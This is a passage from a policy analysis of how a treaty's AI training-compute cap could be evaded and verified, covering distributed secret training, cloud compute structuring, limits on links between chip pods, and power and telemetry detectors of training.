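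The simulator estimates how much of the work is wasted:

useful compute = operations performed × distribution efficiency × model-size factor

Distribution efficiency covers the losses from splitting the run. Rahman puts the loss at 2–10% from infrequent exchanges and about 1% from compression. Drift between copies usually causes a much larger loss, and can leave between 15% and 90% of the work's value.

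The model-size factor reflects a shortage of memory. In the simplest arrangement, every site has to hold the whole model, and 16 H100s have enough memory to train one with up to about 91 billion weights. An evader with a lot of compute therefore has to train too small a model on far too much data. The evader could instead divide one model between sites, but the sites would then have to exchange much more data and compress it, which causes further losses.

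The first column of the table shows how much training in one data center the run would equal, without the model-size factor. The last column includes that factor.

| Target | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent training in one data center, allowing for model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
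| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

Rahman concludes that an evader could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold while staying within every proposed monitoring limit, and could produce models as capable as those at the frontier. The claim about thresholds seems right up to 10^25, but the claim about capability doesn't fit the table very well. The largest configuration costs $3.8 billion and needs 4,706 secret sites, yet it produces a model with the equivalent of about half the training of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. Rahman argues that the last column underrates small models, because developers often deliberately train them for longer than the textbook amount to make them cheaper to run. That is a fair point when the excess is moderate, but in the largest configuration the excess is 51-fold.

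The evidence is also much better for runs split between only a few sites. Rahman fitted the main efficiency estimates to experiments with up to 16 copies and 16 billion weights. In number of copies, two sites are well within that range and 34 are not far outside it, but thousands of sites require a long extrapolation. Rahman says the exact values become very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP. The largest runs would also need tens of trillions of tokens of good text, more than anyone has collected from the open web.

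A longer secret project is more likely to be discovered, so an evader might not want to wait two years. Rahman argues that even a six-month run would far exceed the relevant thresholds. This seems inconsistent with the table, where the 34 sites barely reach 10^25 in 740 days and would complete about a quarter of that in six months. To reach 10^25 in six months, an evader would need at least four times as many sites, and probably more, because efficiency falls as the number of sites grows.

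In the simulator, efficiency falls from 60% with 7 sites to 37% with 34, so it might be around 43% for the 20 sites that could reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. These sites would still perform 10^24 operations in 90 days, and so break the cap on schedule, because the chips hardly have to wait. But the model would be only about as good as one trained with 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP in a single data center. To match one trained there with the full 10^24 FLOP, the 20 sites would need about seven months. Communication between sites therefore mostly reduces the quality of the model, and a state could tolerate that loss.

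### What would make splitting harder

Rahman's first recommendation, to limit the memory of unmonitored sites, is already in the treaty. Earlier drafts limited only speed, and some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed. Fifty of NVIDIA's A100s are about as fast as 16 H100s but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory instead of 1,280, so they can hold a much larger model. The latest draft limits both speed and memory to those of 16 H100s. Rahman estimates that the memory limit makes a run of 10^25 FLOP about 50% more expensive and requires around five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. The memory limit does not affect the two-site run to 10^24 FLOP, which uses 16 H100s at each site and already complies.

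Slowing internet connections would be far more effective. At 10 Mbps, the cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP rises to $2.8 billion. But governments would have to slow everyone's connection, which Rahman considers politically hopeless. Monitoring internet traffic is not much better, because the traffic is encrypted and each site needs less than 40 Mbps, while the average American household can already upload at 57 Mbps.

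Rahman has more confidence in tracking the chips and the people who handle them. A distributed run wastes some of its compute, so it needs more chips than a central one, and a good registry would show more of them missing. It also needs people to buy, install and repair equipment in many places, and any of them might reveal the run. Short-notice inspections could help too, because finding one site may lead inspectors to the rest. (The United States and Russia carried out 18 such inspections a year of each other's nuclear facilities between 2011 and 2022.) Inspectors would have to visit the suspected sites at the same time, since newer training methods can continue after losing a few sites.

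These measures work better against companies than against states. Rahman rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against a private evader but of little use against a state, and rates a chip registry with location checks as highly effective against a private evader and moderately effective against a state. All of these measures also work best when there are many sites, because hundreds of sites and $441 million of purchases leave far more evidence than two sites and $1.6 million, which leave hardly any. The draft treaty's cap is so low that the evader it most needs to catch has the fewest sites and purchases to hide.

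### Splitting a run between cloud companies

A developer that owns no chips can also split a run, by renting from several cloud companies. If the law requires a report on any job above a certain size, the developer can keep each part below that size. This is called compute structuring, after the way money launderers break up a large payment into deposits too small for banks to report. The parts can run one after another, each continuing from the last one's weights, or at the same time, exchanging updates. Kryś and colleagues point out that low-communication methods have made it much easier to run the parts at the same time.

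Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to add the parts up again. For each job, the cloud company would need to know:

- who the customer is, from identity checks like those that banks make
- which chips the customer rented and for how long, which gives the total operations and the rate
- how much data the machines in the job exchange with each other
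- how much data the job exchanges with other jobs, including those at other companies

Companies already collect most of this information for billing and maintenance, but they would have to share their records on large jobs with each other or with a central body. They could replace customers' names with code numbers. Seferis and Fist regard this sharing as the main political obstacle because it has to work across the United States, Europe and China.

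The check has two stages. The first picks out jobs that might be training by comparing their total operations, rate and internal data traffic with set limits. A job that exceeds all three limits counts as training, and one that exceeds only one or two counts as possible training. The limit on operations has to be well below the legal threshold. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24.

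The second stage adds up a customer's suspicious jobs if they follow one another, or if they run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If a customer runs 12 jobs of 10^25 FLOP in succession at three different companies, each job is a tenth of the threshold, but the total is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which prompts a visit from an inspector. The check also flags combinations that exceed a certain rate of computation. A customer who stayed under that rate would need three or four years to train a frontier model, and the model would be out of date by then.

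Seferis and Fist point out that a customer can add meaningless activity to a job but can't remove the operations that training needs, so disguising a job can't bring it back under the limits. This approach causes more false alarms, which they accept because they expect fewer than ten cloud companies to be able to host frontier training, and few customers to be able to pay for it.

They admit that the check would fail if separate jobs could train one model while exchanging almost no data. This might be possible by training the parts of a mixture-of-experts model independently and joining them at the end, but researchers have tried that only on a small scale. Ordinary low-communication training still exchanges too much data for this. In the example above, each site would send around 100 gigabytes a day even with traffic cut by a factor of 2,700. An internet provider may find that unremarkable,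 but a cloud company that can also see a large training job at the site has much more reason to be suspicious, provided that it sets its limit on data traffic low enough.

Identifying customers seems to be a bigger weakness. The procedure adds up each customer's jobs, so it relies on the companies to notice when several apparent customers are the same one. Seferis and Fist support the proposal by reasoning through scenarios and report no trial on real jobs. Kryś and colleagues found that work on identity checks and workload monitoring was advancing too slowly to deal with the risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that a cloud company's records don't cover its competitors' machines or those that organisations own themselves.

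A low cap makes this task harder too. If the companies kept the same hundredfold margin under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, they would have to identify every job above 10^22 FLOP, which is about 6,900 H100-hours, or $12,500 at $1.80 an hour. Many more than ten companies can host a job of that size, and a great many ordinary customers can pay for one, so the argument that false alarms will be few enough to investigate no longer applies.

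## Limiting the links between groups of chips

A split run depends on the connections between its parts. Governments can't realistically slow every home and business connection, but inspectors can control the connections inside a data center they know about, because they can follow every cable. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing such a site into pods, small groups of chips with fast links among themselves and slow links to everything else. A pod could still serve users, since questions and answers are mostly short pieces of text, but the pods could not exchange data fast enough to train one large model together. With 128 chips per pod, as in their example, a site with 10,000 chips would have about 78 pods. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include some limit on link speed.

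### From fixed sets to network switches

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, introduced the idea in 2024 under the name "fixed set". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which each chip connects only to the other chips in its pod and stops working if it detects tampering. In a more flexible version, chips check each other's identity and accept a limited number of partners, and a regulator can change that limit later.

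Repairs are awkward when each pod must keep a fixed set of chips. At the rate Parshall estimates, a pod of 128 chips would need about eight replacements a year, and O'Gara and colleagues leave open how to admit a replacement chip securely.

Scher and Thiergart would instead put the restriction in the network equipment, so that it also works with existing chips. A physical switch on each pod's outside link would allow either ordinary data-center speed, such as 400 gigabits per second, or perhaps 1 megabit per second (Mbps), which is 125 kilobytes per second (KB/s).

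Inspectors could verify the limit without reading the operator's code, weights or data. Cameras would show which setting is on, and inspectors would visit at random to look for changes to the cables. Inspectors would also monitor the supply of network equipment, in case someone made parts that look slow but run faster. A metal enclosure around each pod, called a Faraday cage, could block radio signals from a hidden transmitter.

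Scher and Thiergart rate all this as highly feasible within two years and expect the equipment to be cheap because it needs only small changes to existing products. Joshua Clymer, in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, thinks a year's notice would be enough to remove the fast cables or install limiters securely.

The inspections matter because operators and manufacturers can misreport a link's speed. According to *Where the Chips Fall*, a study from the think tank CSIS, American export controls once relied too heavily on the speed of chips' links, which manufacturers could understate or leave adjustable after the sale. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that a few compromised devices might be enough to connect two pods, so a cheater wouldn't have to tamper with every chip.

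### Gradients and tokens

Training sends far more data between pods than inference does, and the method relies on this difference. In ordinary data-parallel training, the pods have to exchange gradients, the corrections to the model's weights, after every step. For the previous section's model with 100 billion weights, each pod would send 200 gigabytes (GB) per step.

Over a link that carries 10 megabytes per second (MB/s), one exchange takes 5.6 hours, and 10,000 exchanges take over six years. Text needs very little by comparison. If each of the pod's 128 chips produces 1,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, the pod sends

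128 × 1,000 × 4 bytes ≈ 0.5 MB/s

The same link could therefore carry about 20 times the pod's text.

Low-communication training is the main threat to this calculation. If the groups exchange data 100 times less often, only 100 exchanges remain, and they take 23 days, less than the 29 days of computing in the running example. Newer methods also send data while the chips keep computing, so the link might hardly delay the run.

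A run of 10^25 FLOP would need a larger reduction than that, because it has far more than 10,000 steps. With 16 million tokens per step, as in Llama 3.1 405B's training, a model with 100 billion weights would take about a million steps. The operator would have to send 10,000 times less data to get down to the equivalent of 100 full exchanges. Scher and Thiergart think this is probably possible, by exchanging data 100 times less often and compressing it 100-fold, although they admit that multiplying the two reductions is imprecise. The reduction in the previous section's example was 2,700-fold, so 10,000-fold seems a reasonable figure for a cautious verifier to assume.

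The table shows how long the communication alone would take at four link speeds.

| Outside link of each pod | One full exchange | 10,000 full exchanges | Equivalent of 100 full exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 MB/s (1,000 Mbps) | 27 minutes | 185 days | 1.9 days |
| 10 MB/s (80 Mbps) | 5.6 hours | 6.3 years | 23 days |
| 1 MB/s (8 Mbps) | 2.3 days | 63 years | 231 days |
| 125 KB/s (1 Mbps) | 18.5 days | 507 years | 5.1 years |

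Rahman's simulator also suggests that a bandwidth limit has to be very low to matter. The most economical distributed run of 10^25 FLOP costs $2.8 billion at 10 Mbps, $119 million at 30 Mbps and $13 million at 1,000 Mbps, so only the slowest link is a strong barrier. The simulated sites are much smaller than pods, so these costs don't apply to pods, but the pattern probably does.

### How Scher and Thiergart set their limit

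They start from Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers published unusually detailed figures:

1. The gradients come to about 810 GB per step, and a step takes 6.2 seconds, so each pod would have to send and receive 131 GB/s.
2. Low-communication methods might reduce that 10,000-fold, to 13.1 MB/s.
3. For inference, 16 chips can read about 5,000 tokens a second, so 128 chips can read 40,000. At 17 bits per token, this takes 85 KB/s.

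The proposed limit is 125 KB/s, just above what inference needs. Even the low-communication run would need about 105 times that speed to train at full speed, so under the limit it would take about 100 times as long, which is the intended slowdown.

An operator might instead split one model's layers between pods. The pods would then exchange intermediate results for each token, which involve less data than the gradients but at least 1,000 times more than the text. For one such arrangement, Scher and Thiergart calculate that a 125 KB/s link would allow 12.5 tokens a second, or 1,250 if the data sent per token were cut 100-fold. By comparison, Llama's training processed 2.6 million tokens a second.

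Scher and Thiergart present their limit as an illustration, because it relies on public data about one model and on guesses about future methods. Their inference figure is already out of date. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) puts inference on recent hardware at up to about 10,000 tokens a second per chip. At that rate, with two bytes per token, a pod of 72 chips needs 1.4 MB/s, which is 11 times Scher and Thiergart's limit.

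Low-communication training greatly narrows the gap between the bandwidth needed for training and for serving text. By Sarbakysh and Moskvin's figures, training a model with 671 billion weights would need about 134 GB/s in each direction, or 13 MB/s if communication were cut 10,000-fold. A limit that let the pod serve text at full speed would therefore slow low-communication training only about tenfold. A 29-day run would take nine or ten months, which a state might accept.

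Real pods may need much less than the maximum. Clymer estimates from Google's total text traffic that 100 H100-equivalents receive about 20 KB/s on average. Compression could reduce this further, and Scher and Thiergart think it might shrink the text to less than one bit per token. A limit close to the average would delay users at busy times, so the parties would have to decide how much delay to accept.

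### A test on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also built a small prototype, in a project supervised by Scher. They connected two servers with two NVIDIA A100 chips each and measured the traffic between them. Traffic averaged 2–3 GB/s when training a model with 8 billion weights. Text inference produced about 10 KB/s, at least 200,000 times less.

Training the same model with a low-communication method, which exchanged data once every 500 steps, cut total traffic from over 10,000 GB to about 100 GB. Each exchange still produced a burst of 150–200 MB/s, which easily triggered the alert, set at around 1 MB/s.

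Detecting that run was easier than slowing it down would have been. A hard limit of 1 MB/s would let 100 GB through in 28 hours, and the operator could shorten that by compressing the data. The test is therefore evidence of the basic difference between training and inference, but much weaker evidence for the 100-fold slowdown.

The test also used only four chips, far fewer than a production cluster has, and the monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call that version "trivially spoofable". It might be useful to a company that wants to build confidence voluntarily, but a rival state would need separate equipment that both sides can inspect. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention a prototype built by another group, Amodo, that limits traffic with dedicated network processors.

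### Fitting ordinary work under the limit

Text can take up far more of the link than its length suggests. Chatbots often send each token separately with about 200 bytes of packaging, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), which proposes recording a data center's traffic for later checks instead of limiting it. For the pod that produces 128,000 tokens a second, that adds up to about 26 MB/s of packaging. The operator would have to add the packaging outside the pod to keep it off the limited link.

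Scher and Thiergart worried that a limit low enough to stop training might also stop pods from generating images and video. In the four-chip test, traffic peaked at about 700 KB/s when the chips produced an image every two seconds. Video caused less traffic because each clip takes much longer to compute. Both stayed under 1 MB/s, but a full pod would produce many more images than the four older chips in the test.

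*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, Lucid Computing's design for a similar system, estimates that a rack of 72 chips reading mostly images could need 30–60 MB/s, and recommends a limit of 125 MB/s per pod to leave some room. At that speed, the most economical run in the table would spend less than two days on communication, so the limit alone would not protect a cap of 10^25 FLOP. It would be safer to restrict most pods to text and supervise the others more closely, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. Pods could also accept images but produce only text, with separate limits on incoming and outgoing data.

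Loading a model is a bigger problem, because at 125 KB/s, Llama 3.1 405B would take 75 days to reach a pod's memory. Scher and Thiergart would let the operator use the fast setting occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. But the pods could also exchange training data during that time, so someone has to check the traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest first loading the weights onto a server that the verifier trusts, which would confirm that they are allowed before passing them on.

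AI agents, which search the web or run code as they work, need further changes. In Lucid Computing's design, the pod can only request a search, and a computer outside the pod runs it and returns the result as a new request. The company calls this the most burdensome requirement for developers and expects it to disrupt research that needs direct access to data or frequent software changes. Link limits are therefore much better suited to chips that serve users than to chips used for experiments.

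### What a single pod can train

A limit on outside links does not stop training inside a pod. At the running example's 40% utilization, 128 H100s would need 6.2 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, which is too long to be worthwhile. But they would reach the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP in 226 days, and its post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in 23 days.

Smaller pods would help, but they make inference less efficient. To keep a pod from reaching 10^24 FLOP within two years, the verifier would have to limit it to about 40 H100s, or 20 if the operator trained with 8-bit numbers. Around ten chips can hold some of the best models of 2024, but Scher and Thiergart expect inference to be much more efficient in pods of about 128. *AI Inference Fabric Benchmarking* (2026), a working draft from the internet standards body IETF, describes inference as a dominant user of data-center network capacity, so if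 pods are too small, the limiter could slow links that inference uses heavily.

Hardware makers are also putting more computing power into each rack. Lucid Computing's example of a pod is an NVIDIA GB200 rack, whose 72 chips have about as much computing power as 164 H100s. One rack could perform 10^24 FLOP in about six months. The verifier would have to divide the rack or find another way to check it.

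Lucid Computing accepts this gap because its design is meant to stop the training of models much larger than those already in use. Training takes several times as much memory as inference, so a model ten times the size of today's largest would need dozens of pods just to hold one copy. The design also sends users' requests to pods at random, which makes it hard for one pod to pass intermediate results to the right partner. The company estimates that training such a model would take at least 350 times as long. That figure comes from an AI-generated analysis, and nobody had built or attacked the system when the company published the design. The estimate also doesn't apply to a model with 100 billion weights, which fits easily in one pod.

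Reinforcement learning is harder to restrict with link limits than pre-training because it consists largely of inference and needs less communication. Clymer judged that link limits alone might hardly slow training, especially reinforcement learning, but later added that stronger checks to accompany them looked feasible at short notice. A verifier relying only on link limits would have little basis for ruling out a large post-training run.

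The parties would also have to revise the limit as training methods improve. This would be fairly easy because they can adjust network equipment without replacing the chips, and they could remove the limit altogether if large training runs became safe. The method offers little protection against a government that openly leaves the agreement, because that government could restore the fast links just as easily.

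Limiting the links between groups of chips guards against hidden violations without requiring the verifier to work out what the chips were doing. In 29 days, a pod of 128 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, little more than 1% of the cap in the running example. If the pod's outside link was slow enough throughout that period, and inspectors are confident that there was no other connection, the pod could not have taken part in a large pre-training run, whatever software it was running.

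## Telling training from other work by power and chip readings

Where limits on network links would hamper honest work, a verifier could instead try to recognise training from the chips' power draw, without reading the operator's code or data. Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that this would work against a state, because they thought that making training perhaps 20% slower might be enough to disguise it as inference. Experiments in 2026 have gone better than they expected, although none used a real cluster of more than eight chips.

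### The rhythm of training

When a developer trains a large model in the usual way, all the chips work in step, alternating between computing and exchanging corrections, which uses less power. The cycle repeats about once a second. In a simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, which takes its training figures from published measurements, computing fills 55–80% of each cycle, and power drops by about 30% during the exchange.

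When a data center serves many users, its power draw fluctuates irregularly because requests arrive at random and the software regroups them at every step. The contrast with training's regular rhythm grows with the size of the site, because independent fluctuations partly cancel out while synchronized swings add up. Going from one chip to 10,000 multiplies the size of independent fluctuations by about 100 (the square root of 10,000), but the size of training's swings by 10,000.

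Training also changes the activity of each chip. It updates the model's weights, which inference never does. During an update, the chip spends most of its time moving data to and from memory, and its power draw dips briefly.

A verifier can look for these signs at different distances from the chip.

| Instrument | Readings per second | Largest test | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
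| Power meter on the site's supply | At least 2 | Simulation of a data center | Its own meter, and that no equipment between meter and chips smooths the power |
| Current probe on a chip's power cable | 200,000 to 10 million | One chip | Its own probe, and the seals or people guarding it |
| Counters built into the chip | 1 | Eight chips in one server | The chip, and the software that reports the readings, which the operator controls |

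### A power meter for the whole site

Kimpson and colleagues simulated a data center in which one job takes 90% of the AI power and eight small training and fine-tuning runs share the rest. The main job was either training or inference, and the detector had to tell which from five minutes of power readings.

A real training run's rhythm drifts because every step waits for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or the network is congested. Simple tests for a steady rhythm therefore fail. One such test detected 98% of runs with a fixed rhythm but only 23% when the rhythm wandered by 0.4 cycles a second.

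Kimpson and colleagues used a method from sonar that can follow a moving tone. It divides the readings into overlapping 16-second frames, measures how far each frequency stands out in each frame, and finds the path through the frames with the highest score:

score = average over frames of (prominence of the chosen frequency − penalty for changing frequency since the last frame)

The method penalizes slow drift only lightly. Random fluctuations may stand out in a single frame, but a slowly changing path cannot follow them for long. With the threshold set so that 1% of recordings without a large training run raised an alarm, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs at every level of drift.

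The meter needs to take only two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, or with readings averaged over a full second, detection fell to about a third.

Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings. The method still detected at least 95% of recordings at 43 of them. Only one kind hid more than a quarter of the recordings at any setting. They tested two strong versions of that disguise over whole days, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run.

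| Version of the strongest disguise | Five-minute recordings detected | Day-long runs detected | Extra compute needed for the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| More expensive | 45% | All, within six hours | 267% |
| Cheaper | 27% | 87% | 93% |

The version with less overhead was also harder to detect. Neither version slows the chips, but the model learns less from each operation. Retuning the training reduced the overhead of the first version to 81%. The overhead figures come from training a model with only 30 million weights on one chip, so they may not hold for a large model.

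At 93%, the running example would take 56 days instead of 29. That slowdown is much larger than Scher and Thiergart feared, but far short of the hundredfold one they want.

### From five-minute alarms to a verdict on a run

If a detector checks every five-minute window and has a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest site would set off about three false alarms a day, because a day has 288 windows. A thousand honest sites would set off nearly 2,900. If one of a thousand sites were cheating, about ten honest sites would set off an alarm in any given five minutes, so even if the detector never missed the cheater, fewer than a tenth of its alarms would be correct.

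The verifier therefore has to pool evidence from many windows, most simply by counting alarms. If false alarms were independent, an honest site would have ten or more on fewer than one day in a thousand. A run using the more expensive disguise would average about 130 a day.

Counting works only if the verifier fixes the period in advance. Kimpson and colleagues prefer a test that can stop at any time. For each window, they calculate p, roughly the share of windows without a large training run that score at least as high. They then multiply together the factors

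1 ÷ (2√p)

A window with p = 0.5 contributes a factor of 0.7, and a more suspicious one with p = 0.01 contributes 5. At an honest site, the factor averages about 1. If the windows are independent, the product of an honest site's factors has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching 1,000, however long the verifier watches. Five windows in a row with p = 0.01 would be enough to reach 1,000. In 2,000 simulated honest days, the test raised three false alarms.

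Against the cheaper disguise, this test flagged 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Training takes 29 days in the running example, so the warning would usually come long before the model was finished.

For nearly all of the remaining 13% of runs, the evidence does not build up over time, so watching for another 55 days would hardly help. Whether a run escapes depends on its natural rhythm, which the simulation drew at random. An operator who knew the detector would choose a rhythm likely to escape it, so the chance of catching a careful cheater could be much lower than 87%.

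Pooling also fails if an honest site repeatedly does something that looks like training, because the repeated errors look like strong evidence. Kimpson and colleagues tested three classifiers on five workloads that involve no training, including an ordinary program with a similar cycle and inference requests that arrive in regular waves. Each classifier labelled at least 97% of the recordings of every workload as training. Bulk jobs, such as running a model over a large archive, might cause the same error. Inspectors could keep a list of harmless patterns for each site, but an operator who knew the list might disguise training as one of them.

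Asynchronous training has no clear rhythm, because groups of chips keep working without waiting for one another. The classifiers detected between 47% and 100% of recordings of one simulated asynchronous run, and Kimpson and colleagues don't claim that their method covers this kind of training. Operators may also install batteries to smooth the load on the grid, and a large enough battery would hide the rhythm from a meter on the grid side. The verifier could then place a second meter between the battery and the chips.

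The inference half of the simulation is the weakest part of the evidence. Kimpson and colleagues built it from how serving software works and have not checked it against real power readings. The false-alarm rate depends on what honest inference looks like, so a verifier would have to measure that rate again at each site.

### A probe on the chip's power cable

A current probe is a coil that clamps around a cable and picks up the magnetic field of the current inside. The verifier can own the probe, and the readings don't pass through anything the operator controls. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of a single NVIDIA H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, which covered 17 open-weight models doing inference and three kinds of training, and 25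 non-AI workloads.

The classifier was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. It first separates AI from other work and then training from inference. On models left out of its training data, it was right 97% of the time, whereas always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time. The clearest sign of training was the weight update. Accuracy was still about 95% with 256 times fewer readings, so such fast sampling was unnecessary.

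Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four disguises, which cut training speed by 28–69%. With a 69% cut, the running example would take about three months. They tested each disguise on a classifier trained with examples of the other three, a reasonable approximation of a cheater using a new disguise. The classifier detected at least 99% of recordings for three disguises and 48–88% for the fourth. Adding a rule that checks directly for the dip in power raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%. But they designed that rule for this disguise, so its success is weak evidence about untried disguises.

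The test conditions also made the jobs easier to classify than they would be in a working data center, where conditions are much less controlled. Each job ran alone, in a loop, and the inference jobs processed prompts without generating answers.

Fitting 10,000 chips with probes would take a lot of work, which sampling might reduce. If a hidden run used half of a site's chips, five probes on randomly chosen chips would have a 97% chance of covering at least one chip in the run. But an operator who could see the probes would keep the hidden run off those chips, so the verifier might have to put a sealed housing on every cable and keep secret which housings contain a working probe.

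### The chip's own counters

NVIDIA's chips already report how busy they are, how much memory and power they use, how hot they are, and how much data they exchange with the rest of the computer. Reading these counters once a second doesn't noticeably slow the chip or reveal the model's weights or data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings from about 1,400 runs on nine NVIDIA chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200. A random forest classified 30-second windows as training or other work with 98.2% accuracy. It missed about 1% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3% of the other windows as training.

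If inspectors treated each window as a separate alarm, that 3% would mean 88 false alarms per chip per day, or about 880,000 at a site with 10,000 chips, which would be unmanageable. Pooling windows would reduce false alarms less than the arithmetic suggests if the same few kinds of job cause most of the errors. The verifier can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but would then miss more training.

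Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier against disguises in five rounds. In each round they devised new disguises, measured how well these worked, and added them to the classifier's training data, ending with 20 families of disguises. The classifier detected every family when its training data included examples of that family, and an average of 92% when it didn't. The two hardest families came from the last round, when the attacker could study the classifier's inner workings. After training on other disguises, the classifier detected only 43% of one and 87% of the other.

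Disguises that spread training over several chips were among the easiest to detect, with detection rates of 99.6% or more. This is encouraging, because a forbidden run would need many chips. But the largest test used eight chips in one server, and the attackers worked with standard software. Rahman and Tajdari did not test custom low-level code for the chips, which a state could write.

The bigger problem is that the operator's software reads the counters. A dishonest operator could send old readings from a permitted job while the chips trained a model, and no improvement to the classifier would detect the deception. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say their results hold against an operator only if secure hardware protects the counters from tampering.

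Cloud companies are better placed to recognise training because they control the machines their customers rent, so a customer can disguise a job but can't falsify the chips' counters. Seferis and Fist's proposed check for training runs split across companies depends on each company recognising training on its own chips, and counters seem well suited to that.

A power meter outside the computer can also detect activity that the chip's counters miss. Rahman and Tajdari ran 49 workloads on a desktop computer with a power meter at the wall socket. For ordinary work, the chip's reported power closely tracked the power at the wall. Under several disguises, however, the rest of the computer drew 180–230 watts, compared with 68–80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific jobs.

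### Legal training and the amount of hidden work

A compute cap leaves most training legal. A company might run hundreds of training experiments far below 10^25 FLOP, and a perfect detector would flag them all without showing whether any were part of a forbidden run. Detectors are therefore most useful at sites the operator has declared inference-only. Even there, they may miss reinforcement learning, because it consists largely of inference and none of the detector tests reports separate results for it.

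Rahman and Tajdari expect energy use to be hard to disguise, since training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference. But a verifier who knows only the total energy used can't tell exactly how much computation took place, because the energy per operation varies. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* measured between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on an NVIDIA A100, depending mainly on the number format. With 16-bit numbers alone, the range was 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on the numbers being multiplied.

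The verifier has to allow for honest work at the expensive end of that range. If the declared work was really at the cheap end, the difference could power hidden work, which might take as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation with 8-bit numbers. Let h be the share of the chip's 16-bit capacity that the declared work uses. Hidden work, measured against the same capacity, can't exceed either of two limits:

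- energy: h × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26
- time: 2 × (1 − h)

The 0.26 allows for uncertainty about how much power the chip uses when idle, and the 2 reflects the double speed of 8-bit arithmetic. The limits meet at h = 0.42, where both equal 1.16. So in the worst case, the power readings can't rule out more hidden work than the chip could have done in total using 16-bit arithmetic.

It may be that no real schedule can reach that bound, but one built for the purpose hid at least 0.41 of capacity. The bound fell as low as 0.059 when the verifier could also rerun the declared work and observe the chip's operating conditions.

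At full 16-bit speed, the 10,000 chips in the running example could perform 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. If the fractions above also held for H100s, hiding 0.41 of that computation would be enough for the whole forbidden run. Hiding 0.059 would give 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 15% of the cap but still more than the draft treaty allows for an entire model. Total power is therefore too imprecise to verify a low cap, even with a lot of help from other checks.

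### Recording a baseline first

A general classifier has to cope with models, software and chips that were not in its training data, and a disguise succeeds if it merely looks unlike training. Scher and Thiergart propose a narrower check, which requires the operator to let an inspector see its code for a short time:

1. The operator runs one of its usual permitted jobs, such as inference with a particular model on 128 H100s.
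2. The inspector reads the code, confirms that the chips are running it, and records signals such as power draw and network traffic.
3. The inspector's access ends, and from then on the verifier compares new readings with the recording.
4. If the readings move too far from the recording, the inspector may look at the code again.

Hidden training then has to look like one particular job. Scher and Thiergart expect this method to suit large inference services, because a small number of popular models probably account for much of the work. The inspector could watch a model answer harmless questions and never see it handle secret ones, since a question's subject should make little difference to the readings. The code would still be very sensitive, so they suggest that inspectors could live at the site for a time, with restricted communication home. They rate the method as highly feasible within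 two years, but leave open how stable the recordings would be and how narrowly to define a job.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) appears to be the first published test of this idea with a sensor outside the chip. It used a current probe on a single H200 running a small model with 168 million weights. The declared work was generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle. Kimpson fitted a detector to recordings of this work alone, with no examples of training, and set its alarm threshold on separate recordings.

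The detector flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, which lasted from five seconds to four minutes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the disguises were not designed to beat this detector, and they did not include the kind that had worked best against the earlier classifiers.

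Kimpson also tried two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on the new recordings. One flagged every recording of prompt reading as training. The other rarely made that mistake but missed the hardest disguise completely. Both had done well on the data they were built for, so their failures here support Scher and Thiergart's worry that a general classifier may not transfer to another operator's work.

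The detector's accuracy depends on the recordings used to build its baseline. When Kimpson left idle time and prompt reading out, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which made the monitor useless but the fault obvious. A less obvious fault arose when the recordings used to set the threshold included a kind of work missing from the main baseline. The threshold rose so far that the detector missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms. A small amount of training in the recordings could also make the detector miss training without any obvious sign of a fault.

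The inspector therefore has to control what runs while recording the baseline, and should then test the detector with known training. Testing with ordinary training can mislead, since one contaminated detector flagged it almost every time but missed disguised training, so the test should resemble the hidden work as closely as possible. The baseline should also cover several days, because a detector built on a short recording of a single run flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

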